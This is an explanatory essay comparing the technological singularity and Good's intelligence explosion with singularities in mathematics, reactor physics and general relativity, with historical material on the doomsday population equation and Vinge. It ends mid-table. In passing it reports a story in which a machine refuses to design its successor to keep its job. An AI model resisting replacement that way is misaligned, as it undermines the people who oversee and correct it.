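# The technological singularity as an intelligence feedback loop, and how it compares with singularities in physics

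## What a singularity is in mathematics and in physics

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point or period in which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, advances beyond what people can follow or predict. The argument for it is that intelligence produces technology, and technology may in turn raise intelligence, by improving human brains or building artificial minds. If it does, the improved minds can make better technology, which raises intelligence again. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence (AI), said in a 2007 talk that using technology to improve intelligence "closes the loop and potentially creates a positive feedback cycle". He compared the result to a pen balanced on one end, which falls all the way once it tilts slightly. Most of the dispute is about whether the loop would behave this way.

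The word "singularity" came to this idea from mathematics and physics, where it has several exact meanings. The differences between them matter when the word is borrowed for another field.

### Functions without a value

As a positive number x shrinks towards zero, the function 1/x grows past every finite number. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001. At zero itself the function has no value, because division by zero has no meaning. Mathematicians call that point a singularity. The phrase "goes to infinity" is shorthand for this growth without limit, but the function does not equal infinity at any x.

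Not all singularities are like that of 1/x. In *What is a singularity?* (2014), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder starts with any point where a function is undefined, then distinguishes several types. Some singularities are removable: x²/x has no value at zero, but the gap can be filled by setting the value to zero. The singularity of 1/x is a pole, and multiplying the function by x removes it. An essential singularity remains after multiplication by any power of x, and it can look harmless. Hossenfelder's example is e^(−1/x) at x = 0. As x approaches zero from the positive side, the function approaches zero, and so do its slope, the slope of its slope and so on. Extrapolating from those zeros would give a flat line, but the function is enormous just below x = 0. The problem here is the failure of extrapolation more than the large number, which is relevant because the earliest talk of a singularity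 in technology used the word "essential".

### Growth that reaches infinity on a date

Now let the horizontal axis be time. Let A be a quantity that grows, such as some measure of ability, and let dA/dt stand for the amount A gains per unit of time. A simple family of equations ties that rate to the size A has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k scales the growth rate, and the growth exponent p sets how strongly size feeds back into growth. This equation is the standard starting point for models of AI that improves AI. Ord (2026) works through its regimes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where the exponent is written r instead of p.

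Dividing both sides of dA/dt = kA^p by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(p−1), which is usually quoted in per cent per year. When p is below 1, this rate falls as A grows, and A falls ever further behind any exponential. Its absolute growth still speeds up if p is between 0 and 1 (at p = ½, A grows roughly as the square of time), stays constant if p is 0, and slows if p is negative. When p equals 1, the proportional rate is constant, so growth is exponential, like money at fixed compound interest. When p is above 1, the proportional rate rises as A grows. This is hyperbolic growth, and it ends in a finite-time singularity, meaning that A exceeds every finite value before a fixed date.

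For example, if k = 0.1, p = 2 and A starts at 1, the equation is dA/dt = 0.1A², and its solution is A = 10/(10 − t). This is the function 1/x again, multiplied by 10, where x = 10 − t is the time remaining.

| Time | p = 0 | p = ½ | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.72 | no finite value |

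The exponential (p = 1) has not even tripled by time 10, while the hyperbola (p = 2) grows without bound as time approaches 10. The difference comes from how long each doubling takes. With p = 2, the first doubling takes 5 units of time, the next 2.5, and the next 1.25. The total gets closer to 10 with each doubling but never reaches it, so infinitely many doublings fit before that date. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 units, so infinitely many of them need infinite time.

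Halfway to the singularity, the two curves are still close, at 1.65 and 2. The gap is even smaller when p is only slightly above 1. For a start at A = 1, the singularity occurs at time 1/(k(p − 1)), so with k = 0.1 it occurs at time 100 for p = 1.1 and at time 1,000 for p = 1.01. At time 10, the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 2.87, compared with 2.72 for the exponential (p = 1). Only the curve with p = 1.1 has a singularity, but it would be hard to tell the two apart using noisy data from the early part of the curve.

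### Feedback and loop gain

A feedback loop often works in separate passes, as when one machine helps to design the next, which helps to design the one after. The loop's gain is the amount of further improvement that each unit of improvement produces on the next pass. If the gain is 0.5, one unit of improvement brings half a unit on the next pass, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the total comes to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, double the original improvement. For any gain g below 1 the total is 1/(1 − g), so a gain of 0.9 multiplies the first improvement by 10 and a gain of 0.99 multiplies it by 100. At a gain of exactly 1, every pass adds as much as the one before, and the total grows steadily without limit. Above 1, the total also has no limit, and each pass adds more than the last, so with a gain of 1.5 the tenth pass alone adds about 58 units.

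A microphone in front of its own loudspeaker is a familiar example of feedback. The microphone picks up sound from the speaker, the amplifier boosts it, and the speaker sends it round again. If the sound comes back weaker each time, the room only sounds a little hollow, but if it comes back stronger, the system howls. The howl grows until the amplifier reaches its maximum output and the gain around the loop drops back to 1, so it never becomes infinitely loud.

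The same arithmetic describes a nuclear chain reaction, which engineers measure carefully because their safety depends on it. A neutron that splits a uranium nucleus releases more neutrons, which may split further nuclei. The University of Idaho's *Neutron multiplication factor* defines the factor k as the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous generation, so k is the loop gain of the chain reaction (and is unrelated to the constant k in the growth equation). The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Spontaneous fission still releases a small number of neutrons in a reactor that has been shut down, and Groh (2004), in the training text *Supplement to Chapter 9 of Reactor Physics Fundamentals*, treats the core as an amplifier of those neutrons. If 1,024 fresh neutrons enter in each generation, the population settles at 2,048 when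 k is 0.5 and at 2,560 when k is 0.6.

Another lesson from Groh's text that applies to any loop is that nothing dramatic happens as k crosses 1. For the first half-minute or so after a small adjustment, a core slightly below the threshold and a core at it respond almost identically, so an operator watching the power cannot easily tell them apart. After some minutes, the rise levels off in the core below the threshold but continues in the other.

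The other concerns speed. Gain determines whether a loop runs away, and the time one pass takes, called the generation time, determines how fast. Most neutrons in a reactor last about a thousandth of a second. About half a per cent appear seconds later, from the decay of fission fragments, and these delayed neutrons lengthen the average cycle to under a fifth of a second, which gives the operators time to act. If k rises far enough above 1 that the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, the operators lose that time. In Groh's calculation, a k of about 1.008 raises the power fiftyfold in less than a second.

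Loop gain and the growth exponent are related, and both have a threshold at 1, but the thresholds mean different things. A gain below 1 means growth approaches a ceiling, while an exponent below 1 means growth slows in percentage terms but never stops. A loop whose gain stays fixed above 1, with passes of fixed length, grows exponentially, so it eventually passes every bound but is still finite at any given date. A finite-time singularity requires faster than exponential growth, as in the worked example, where each doubling took half as long as the one before.

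### The black hole and its horizon

In physics, the word "singularity" usually brings black holes to mind. General relativity, which Albert Einstein published in 1915, treats gravity as the curvature of space-time, the four-dimensional combination of space and time. An object in free fall, with no floor or rocket pushing on it, follows the straightest path the curvature allows. If enough mass is packed into a small enough region, the curvature creates a black hole, a region from which nothing can escape, not even light.

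The critical size is the Schwarzschild radius, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009) gives as about three kilometres for the Sun and a little under a centimetre for the Earth. Once a body has shrunk inside its own Schwarzschild radius, no force can stop its collapse, because that would require pushing matter outwards faster than light. The body need not be very dense, since a couple of hundred million Suns' worth of ordinary water would lie within its own Schwarzschild radius.

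The event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can get out. Suppose an astronaut falls in while flashing a lamp once a second. Colleagues far away receive the flashes at longer and longer intervals, redder and fainter. They never receive a flash sent at or after the crossing, so to them the astronaut seems to freeze just above the horizon. The astronaut notices nothing at the crossing. No local measurement could find the horizon, because its position depends on the whole future of the black hole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, where the horizon lies now depends on what falls in later.

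An event horizon is a limit on what outsiders can see, and space-time does not break down there. Popular writing often confuses the horizon with the singularity, which frustrates Hossenfelder. She notes that a black hole without a singularity would still be a black hole, because the horizon defines it. The distinction matters for the comparison that the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later drew between black holes and machine intelligence.

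### Where paths end

The singularity lies further in. Physicists define a singularity by paths that cannot continue. A freely falling object follows its path for a finite time by its own clock, and then the path ends because there is no more space-time for it to continue into. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry says that the traveller would "run out of world". Physicists use this definition, rather than picturing a tiny, infinitely dense object at the centre, because if the geometry of space-time fails somewhere, no place remains there for an object to occupy.

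When a path through space-time ends, the curvature usually grows without bound along it. This happens inside a standard black hole and, tracing time backwards, at the Big Bang. But ending paths and unbounded curvature do not always occur together, and theorists have never agreed on a definition of a singularity that covers every case. In 1968 the mathematical physicist Robert Geroch described a space-time where every free-fall path goes on forever, yet an astronaut with a finite amount of rocket fuel can steer onto a path that ends. The free-fall definition counts that space-time as having no singularity, even though the astronaut's path ends.

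### Schwarzschild's two infinities

In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild found the first exact solution of Einstein's equations, which describes the space around a spherical mass. The formula contains the factor 1 − 2m/r and its reciprocal, 1/(1 − 2m/r). Here m is the mass, in units that set the speed of light and the strength of gravity to 1, and r measures the distance from the centre. The formula fails at two values of r. At r = 0, the fraction 2m/r is infinite. At r = 2m, which is the horizon, the factor is zero and its reciprocal is one divided by zero. The two failures look equally serious in the formula, and for decades physicists spoke of a "Schwarzschild singularity" at the horizon.

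Penrose (1969), in *Gravitational Collapse*, shows why that name misled people. Suppose an observer in a rocket follows the surface of a collapsing star inwards. The trip to r = 2m takes forever on Schwarzschild's time coordinate t, but a finite time on the observer's own clock. Either something violent then destroys the observer at r = 2m, or the observer enters a region that Schwarzschild's coordinates do not cover. Replacing t with a new time coordinate, v = t + r + 2m log(r − 2m), shows that the second is correct. The formula for the same space-time now contains no infinity at r = 2m and extends smoothly inwards, so the observer passes through r = 2m unharmed.

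A coordinate singularity is an infinity that comes from the chosen system of measurement and disappears under another. Longitude has one at the North Pole. The closer a person walking at a steady pace passes to the pole, the faster they cross lines of longitude, with no upper limit, even though the surface there is ordinary.

Changing coordinates does not remove the singularity at r = 0. The curvature there grows in proportion to 1/r³, and a body feels it as a tidal force that stretches it in one direction and squeezes it in another. Every falling observer meets this force, whatever the coordinates, and near r = 0 it grows until it pulls atoms apart. At the horizon it is finite. Penrose calculates that for a black hole heavier than a hundred million Suns, the tidal force at the horizon would be no stronger than the one on a body falling freely near the Earth's surface. The test for a physical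 singularity is therefore whether something an observer could measure grows without bound, or a path really ends. When a curve of AI ability shoots upwards, we can similarly ask whether the rise is in something measurable or comes from the choice of scale.

### What Penrose proved in 1965

Schwarzschild's solution and the standard calculations of a collapsing star both assumed perfect spherical symmetry. In such a collapse, every particle falls straight towards the centre, so a singularity there is unsurprising. Real stars spin and are not perfectly symmetrical, so their matter might miss the centre and fly apart again without forming a singularity.

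Penrose (1965), in *Gravitational collapse and space-time singularities*, ruled out most of that escape using what he called a trapped surface. If an ordinary sphere flashes all over at once, one shell of light moves inwards and shrinks, and another moves outwards and grows. A trapped surface is a closed surface where gravity is so strong that both shells shrink. One forms inside the horizon of a collapsing sphere, and a moderately lumpy star also forms one when it collapses, because exact symmetry is not required.

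The theorem then shows that a well-behaved space-time containing a trapped surface cannot meet all four of these conditions: energy is nowhere negative, space at the starting moment is infinite, everything that happens later develops from that moment, and every ray of light can go on for ever. The proof is by contradiction. Light leaving the trapped surface is already converging, and matter with non-negative energy can only focus it further, an effect that Einstein Online's *The Singularity Theorem (Nobel Prize in Physics 2020)* compares to that of a lens. Neighbouring rays therefore cross within a finite distance, so the outer edge of the region that the trapped surface can influence closes up and is finite. But paths traced back from that edge to the starting moment have to cover the whole of infinite space, which is impossible for a finite, closed edge. So if the other conditions are true,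 some ray of light must come to an end.

The proof is powerful because it does not rely on symmetry. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014), in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem*, count it as the first singularity theorem in the modern form, and credit Penrose with the idea of characterising singularities by the endings of paths. Contrary to what people often suppose, the theorem does not show that curvature becomes infinite or that a horizon always hides the singularity from view. The 1965 paper left the question about horizons open, and Penrose wrote in 1969 that nothing was known of the detailed nature of the singularity in a general collapse.

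Penrose did not conclude that paths in the real universe must end. He thought it justifiable to hold that nature does not permit physical singularities. If so, he wrote, at least one of the following must be true inside the collapsing star: energy is negative somewhere, Einstein's equations are wrong, space-time is incomplete, or the concept of space-time stops making sense at extreme curvature, possibly because of quantum effects.

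### How physicists read an infinity

The last of those options is close to what most physicists believe. When an equation gives an infinite answer for something measurable, physicists generally conclude that the theory behind it no longer applies. For example, Newton's law makes the pull of a point-like mass infinite at zero distance, and ray optics makes light infinitely bright along the curved line that a lamp throws onto the surface of a cup of coffee. Nobody expects to measure either infinity. The line on the coffee has finite brightness because light is a wave, which ray optics ignores.

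It is less settled whether the singularities in general relativity are physically real. Many physicists think the theory stops being valid where it predicts them, and Hossenfelder reports a widespread belief that quantum effects remove the singularity inside a black hole. Others accept singularities as a real and surprising feature of the world. There is no complete quantum theory of gravity to settle the question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites recent work by the physicist Aron Wall that makes it harder to hope that quantum effects will remove singularities.

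Fluids provide a newer example of a singularity, and one whose resolution is known. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of liquids and gases, and for about ninety years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI proved that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a formal check in the programming language Lean confirmed the proof. The fluid starts at rest, and a smooth force acts on it. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, getting thinner and faster, and its speed grows without bound in a finite time.

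In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, whenever the time left before the singularity falls by a factor of 100, the radius of the vortex core shrinks tenfold and the speed rises slightly more than tenfold. But the volume shrinks so quickly that the core's energy falls towards zero. Finite energy therefore does not prevent a finite-time singularity in an equation.

A singularity in a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations does not mean that water can move infinitely fast. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the usual explanation that the equations treat a fluid as continuous, but real fluids consist of molecules, so close to the singularity one would have to track the molecules instead. Freiberger's *Has AI cracked a $1m maths problem?* (2026) adds that the equations can still be used for aircraft design and weather forecasting, since these uses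 lie well inside the range where the equations work.

Ord reads the singularity in the growth equation this way, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. On this reading, some effect missing from the equation must take over before the date on which A has no finite value, just as crowding eventually slows exponential growth in a population. A runaway is still possible, because the hyperbola could fit the facts while ability rises by many orders of magnitude, though it could also fail almost at once. For the vortex, physicists know that molecules set the limit and can estimate where it lies. The equation dA/dt = kA^p contains no such limit, so estimating how far A gets before it departs from the hyperbola requires evidence about the thing that is growing.

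## The first statements of a runaway, 1958 to 1966, and the population equation that failed

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped design early electronic computers and died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote it for the American Mathematical Society. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing the way people live. He wrote that this trend gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue.

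That sentence is the only record of the conversation. Ulam did not say when it took place or which of them used the word. In December 1957 he sent the physicist Robert Oppenheimer a draft containing the same sentence, and described the draft as written in haste (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958).

The sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Vinge, in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that von Neumann meant normal progress, not the creation of superhuman minds. Von Neumann's 1955 Fortune essay, *Can We Survive Technology*, supports this reading. In it he worried about fast technology on a finite planet. He argued that the industrial revolution had stayed safe because it always had more territory and larger political units to expand into, and that it had now run out of room.

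Ulam and von Neumann, both mathematicians, would have known the technical meaning of "essential singularity", and it suits the remark quite well. Ulam also wrote that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his forecasts through "a sort of analytic continuation". This means extending a function beyond the region where its values are known, and a singularity is a point the extension cannot pass through. On this interpretation, the remark was about the limits of forecasting and did not require any quantity to become infinite. Ulam credits von Neumann with mostly correct guesses about the Second World War, but the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

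### The doomsday equation

Two years later, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois published a growth law that did reach infinity, and on a specific date. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) starts from the usual equation for a population of *N* individuals, d*N*/d*t* = *aN*, where *a* is the birth rate minus the death rate. If *a* is constant, the population grows exponentially. Biologists usually assume that *a* falls as *N* rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population then levels off.

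For humans, the three engineers proposed the reverse. Their explanation borrowed from game theory, a field that von Neumann had founded. Animals that cannot communicate well play against one another, but people can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect a single player whose opponent is nature. A bigger coalition plays better, so a should rise with N. They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a₀ and k are constants, which gives

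dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p under another name, with an exponent p of 1 + 1/k. (The two equations use the letter k for different things.) The exponent is above 1 for any positive k, so the growth is hyperbolic. The engineers then fitted the solution to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

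where t is the year. The fitted k of 0.99 makes p almost exactly 2, and each doubling therefore takes about half of the time remaining. The typical deviation from the 24 estimates was only about 7 per cent. As for the date, 2026.87 is 87 per cent of the way through 2026, which is 13 November, a Friday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so naming the day was a joke, though Science News' *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960) put it in a headline.

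Von Foerster and colleagues argued that the extrapolation could be trusted. They calculated that, with only the population figures available in their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 they had to extend the formula only 4 per cent beyond the data. The formula fits two thousand years of data very well, but when they ran it backwards beyond that period, it absurdly put the first human being about 200 billion years ago, many times the age of the universe.

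The table compares the equation with population estimates. The economist Michael Kremer collected those up to 1990 from historians, archaeologists and the United Nations for *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The last two rows use more recent estimates.

| Date | Equation (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 1000 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
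| 1500 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| 1800 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1900 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 13 November 2026 | no finite value | 8.3 |

The equation does not fit these newer estimates to within 7 per cent, and its figure for the year 1 is too low by nearly half. But nobody counted the world's population in the year 1, and both columns still show that growth kept speeding up.

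By the 1980s, the world's population was growing more slowly than the equation required, but its earlier lead kept the total above the curve until the mid-1990s. In Kremer's data, the population grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, 1.9 per cent in the 1970s and 1.8 per cent in the 1980s, while the equation required 1.6, 1.9 and 2.4 per cent. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994, halfway between the 1960 paper and its doomsday. The growth rate is therefore a better test of whether a real quantity is still on a hyperbola, because the total can take well over a decade to show the change.

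By 2020 the equation's prediction was more than three times the actual population. Growth could not have followed the equation up to the singularity, because in late 2024 the population would have had to double within a year, which means about two births for every woman and girl alive. On the last day before the singularity, the equation gives some 60 trillion people, with about two square metres of land each. The engineers wrote that technology had always kept up with population, so their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death."

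### More people, more ideas

Coalitions against nature explain the good fit only loosely. Economists usually give a more definite explanation, that more people have more ideas and those ideas then support more people. Kremer turned this into a model with two assumptions.

The first is about ideas. Inventing the plough takes the same effort whether a thousand or a million people will use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large makes twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So the level of technology, A, grows at a proportional rate of gN, where N is the population and g is research productivity per person.

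The second comes from Thomas Malthus. When technology improves, people have more to eat and more of their children survive, until the larger population brings income back down to the level at which births just replace deaths. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, describe the expected result as a larger but not significantly richer population. Kremer writes output on a fixed amount of land as A × N^α, where A is technology and N is population. The exponent α is below 1 because each additional worker on the same land adds less than the last. Income per person is then A × N^(α−1), which stays constant only if N grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as A. If α is two-thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports 3 per cent more people.

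Putting the two assumptions together gives

dN/dt = (g / (1 − α)) × N²

Kremer gave a reason for the exponent to be 2, which is almost exactly the value von Foerster and colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

He then tested the prediction that the population growth rate should be proportional to population, using 37 periods from one million BC to 1990. Each additional billion people was associated with about half a percentage point more growth per year, and population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. That share fell to 62 per cent when he gave longer periods more weight to allow for the uneven gaps between estimates. When he estimated the exponent from the data, the results corresponded to a p between about 1.9 and 2.4.

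Any two quantities that rise through history will tend to correlate, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Kremer's other test is more interesting. When the ice sheets melted, around 10,000 BC, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. If larger populations produce more ideas, the larger regions should have developed more advanced technology, and by 1500 they had. The Old World had the most advanced technology and nearly five people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, with about 0.4 people per square kilometre. Australia had hunter-gatherers and the boomerang. Tasmanians had no boomerangs and no longer knew how to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer puts the odds of getting this order by chance at 1 in 120.

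That calculation includes size as the only possible cause of the order, but five regions can differ in many other ways, including land quality. The simple model also predicts a population density for the Americas that is only about a sixth of the estimated figure. The evidence for the direction of the effect is persuasive, although the numbers are rough.

Kremer also considered a loop without people, in which technology directly produces more technology. To match the history of population, each doubling of the level of technology would have to make its proportional growth rate eight times higher. Technology roughly doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not rise by anywhere near that much. He concluded that existing technology alone does not cause runaway progress. The historical loop needed a growing number of people to invent things.

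### How the loop broke

In the simple model, population responds instantly to better technology, but people take decades to raise children and can have only a limited number. Once inventions arrived faster than the population could grow, income per person began to rise and kept rising.

Over most of history, richer people had more surviving children, but at modern incomes the relationship reverses. Kremer's reasons include that when wages are higher, parents, especially women, give up more pay for the time they spend raising a child, and that parents with more education tend to have fewer children. As birth rates fell, population growth slowed, even though technology could still support more people. Kremer notes that without this change, his equation would have reached an infinite population in finite time.

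So the loop broke because its own success made people rich enough to want smaller families, not because food or land ran out, which is what most people in 1960 were arguing about. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, puts the turning point at about 1970, more than fifty years before the singularity, when the population was under 4 billion and far below any physical limit on crowding. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who hold that singularities in such equations "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Population growth fits this description if the date of the singularity is not taken as the date of the change.

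This is a useful precedent for judging hyperbolas today, because it shows that a real feedback loop can follow one for two thousand years, for reasons economists can explain, and still leave it long before the curve becomes steep. The equation for N could not predict the departure because it does not include income or family size.

It is much harder to draw conclusions about machines. The population equation failed because better technology stopped leading to more people, and AI might replace that link. A company with enough computing power can run another copy of an AI researcher immediately, without waiting twenty years for a child to grow up or depending on how many children people choose to have. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, therefore suggests that AI could make a singularity possible again by turning money into researchers. A month before the predicted doomsday, Li, Gao and colleagues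 (2026) wrote in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that hyperbolic growth had returned as a hypothesis about software.

But replacing the broken link does not guarantee that the others will hold. New ideas may get harder to find, or the researchers may have to wait for chips, electricity or experimental results. Population history is not enough to settle this, because for most of it the number of inventors grew too slowly to test those links.

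### Good's intelligence explosion

While von Foerster's group was fitting curves to human population data, the British statistician Irving John Good was working on a feedback loop involving machines. The computing pioneer Alan Turing had already said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip us (quoted in Muehlhauser, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). Good proposed a mechanism by which this could happen.

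I. J. Good gave an early version of the runaway argument in a lecture at IBM in December 1958, the year Ulam's obituary of von Neumann appeared. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), Good imagined a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, that could design a better one. He said an "explosion" would then clearly occur, and people could hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. He also guessed that a mechanical brain would be of little use until it was near a "critical size", a phrase that recalls the nuclear chain reaction. If so, the world would go very quickly from having no good machines to having many. Good therefore wanted more work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people time to adapt.

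Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described how the first such machine might come about. The hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine equal to a human baby would cost many times more, but one equal to the baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. Its makers could then educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical machine. By "explosive" progress Good meant progress far faster than any before in science, which does not involve infinity.

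The version that everyone quotes came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, packed the argument into three sentences, which come apart as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
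3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument applies only if somebody builds the first machine. Good thought this would probably happen in the twentieth century, and in 1962 he had guessed 1978. He was wrong about the dates, but they do not affect what such a machine would do.

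Good answered some objections. The engineer B. V. Bowden had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought that one costing twice as much could probably be ultraintelligent. He also mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. Good replied that the machine could improve itself instead, by adding new equipment.

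### What Good left unstated

The weak point is the word "unquestionably". That designing machines is an intellectual activity is hard to dispute, and one round of improvement follows fairly naturally. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a much better designer than people should be able to design something better than that machine. (Even here there is a small gap, because Good compares the machine with a single person, and it takes large teams to design computers.)

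The second round is less certain. The new machine is a better designer than its predecessor, but it is also harder to improve on. An explosion requires gains in skill to keep up with gains in difficulty round after round, and Good's definition doesn't ensure that they will. Kendiukhov points out that Good never wrote down an explicit mathematical model, and without one it is easy to miss how much the argument assumes.

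The improvements must be large enough to sustain a runaway. With a loop gain of one half, a first improvement of 10 per cent leads to one of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good says, but none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Yudkowsky later made the size of these returns the central question.

The improvements also have to be repeatable, so designers must not reach a limit. In 1962 Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons might become impossible to organise, as a business can become too large to manage, and that machines might turn out to be fantastically useful for handling information without ever being brilliant. He bet against such a limit, at odds he described as better than even. An editor warned in a note to the same essay that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial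 intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them. Designing the next machine could become such a problem.

Good's three sentences also contain no unit of time. If each machine were twice as good as the last but took ten years to design and build, the improvement would average about 7 per cent a year. That would be roughly a thousandfold improvement over a century, but not an explosion in the sense Good gave the word in 1962. The pace of Good's loop would depend on how long it takes to design, build and teach a machine, whereas human generations set the pace of Kremer's. Much of the work on a new machine is physical, and a cleverer designer may not be able to speed it up.

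Finally, the materials must not run short. Good estimated that simulating a human brain would cost around a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would raise so much without seeing the machine first. But he treated money and equipment as obstacles to the first machine only. In his account, later machines acquire what they need, including the new equipment that a reluctant machine would use to improve itself. If each design needs more parts than the last, the machines must use some of their intelligence to make the parts or earn the money to buy them, so the loop also depends on factories and markets.

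All of these assumptions might be true of some future machine, but they are claims about engineering and economics, and they don't follow from Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The philosopher David Chalmers later gave a more formal version of the argument.

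## Vinge's comparison with a black hole, and where it holds

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, encountered the singularity as a problem in plotting stories. He once tried to write a story similar to one about the first human with amplified intelligence. The magazine editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, opens with Vinge's account of the episode. An author can describe a faster spaceship without knowing how to build one, but can't work out what a character far cleverer than the author would think of.

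Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in a short opinion piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The key passage appears in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry. Once people create intelligences greater than their own, Vinge wrote, history will reach a change "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" in the middle of a black hole. He thought this already troubled science fiction writers, who needed a nuclear war to slow progress if they wanted to set a story in an intelligible world more than a century ahead.

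Vinge compared the technological singularity to the centre of a black hole, where the physical singularity is. But his word "impenetrable" better describes the horizon, and many later writers compared the technological singularity to that instead.

In March 1993 Vinge presented a fuller version of the idea at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. He dropped the black hole comparison and defined the singularity as a point "where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He expected the creation of minds with greater than human intelligence to cause it. He listed four ways this might happen: a computer could become superhumanly intelligent, a large network and its users could do so together, people could become so closely linked to computers that the combination counted as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain.

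Vinge expected this within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, four years of that period remain.

### Two claims under one name

Vinge made one claim about speed and another about foresight, and it is easy to take evidence for either as evidence for both.

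Vinge argued that progress would keep accelerating. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can work through "what if" questions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, including the creation of more intelligent machines "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called this an exponential runaway, but growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the last.

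Vinge claimed that people living before the singularity cannot know what will come after it. He wrote of "an opaque wall across the future", which he said science fiction writers had felt first because their job was to imagine the future.

Neither claim implies the other. Engineers can calculate the power of a runaway nuclear chain reaction at each moment, and the hyperbola A = 10/(10 − t) has an exact value at every time before t = 10. A single superhuman mind that never improved itself would not be a runaway, but people might still have no idea what it would do next.

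Critics soon pressed Vinge to say which claim he meant. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea in 1998, and 13 did. In his replies, Vinge reduced it to two statements, neither of which included the runaway: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for a few more years, and such intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked about near-vertical progress, Vinge called it a plausible side effect. He still expected the change to be extremely fast, but his definition now centred on foresight rather than speed.

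### The comparison, feature by feature

Someone who borrows the word "singularity" may have any of several features of a black hole in mind. The table compares six of them with Vinge's version of the technological singularity.

| Feature | In physics | In the technological claim | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
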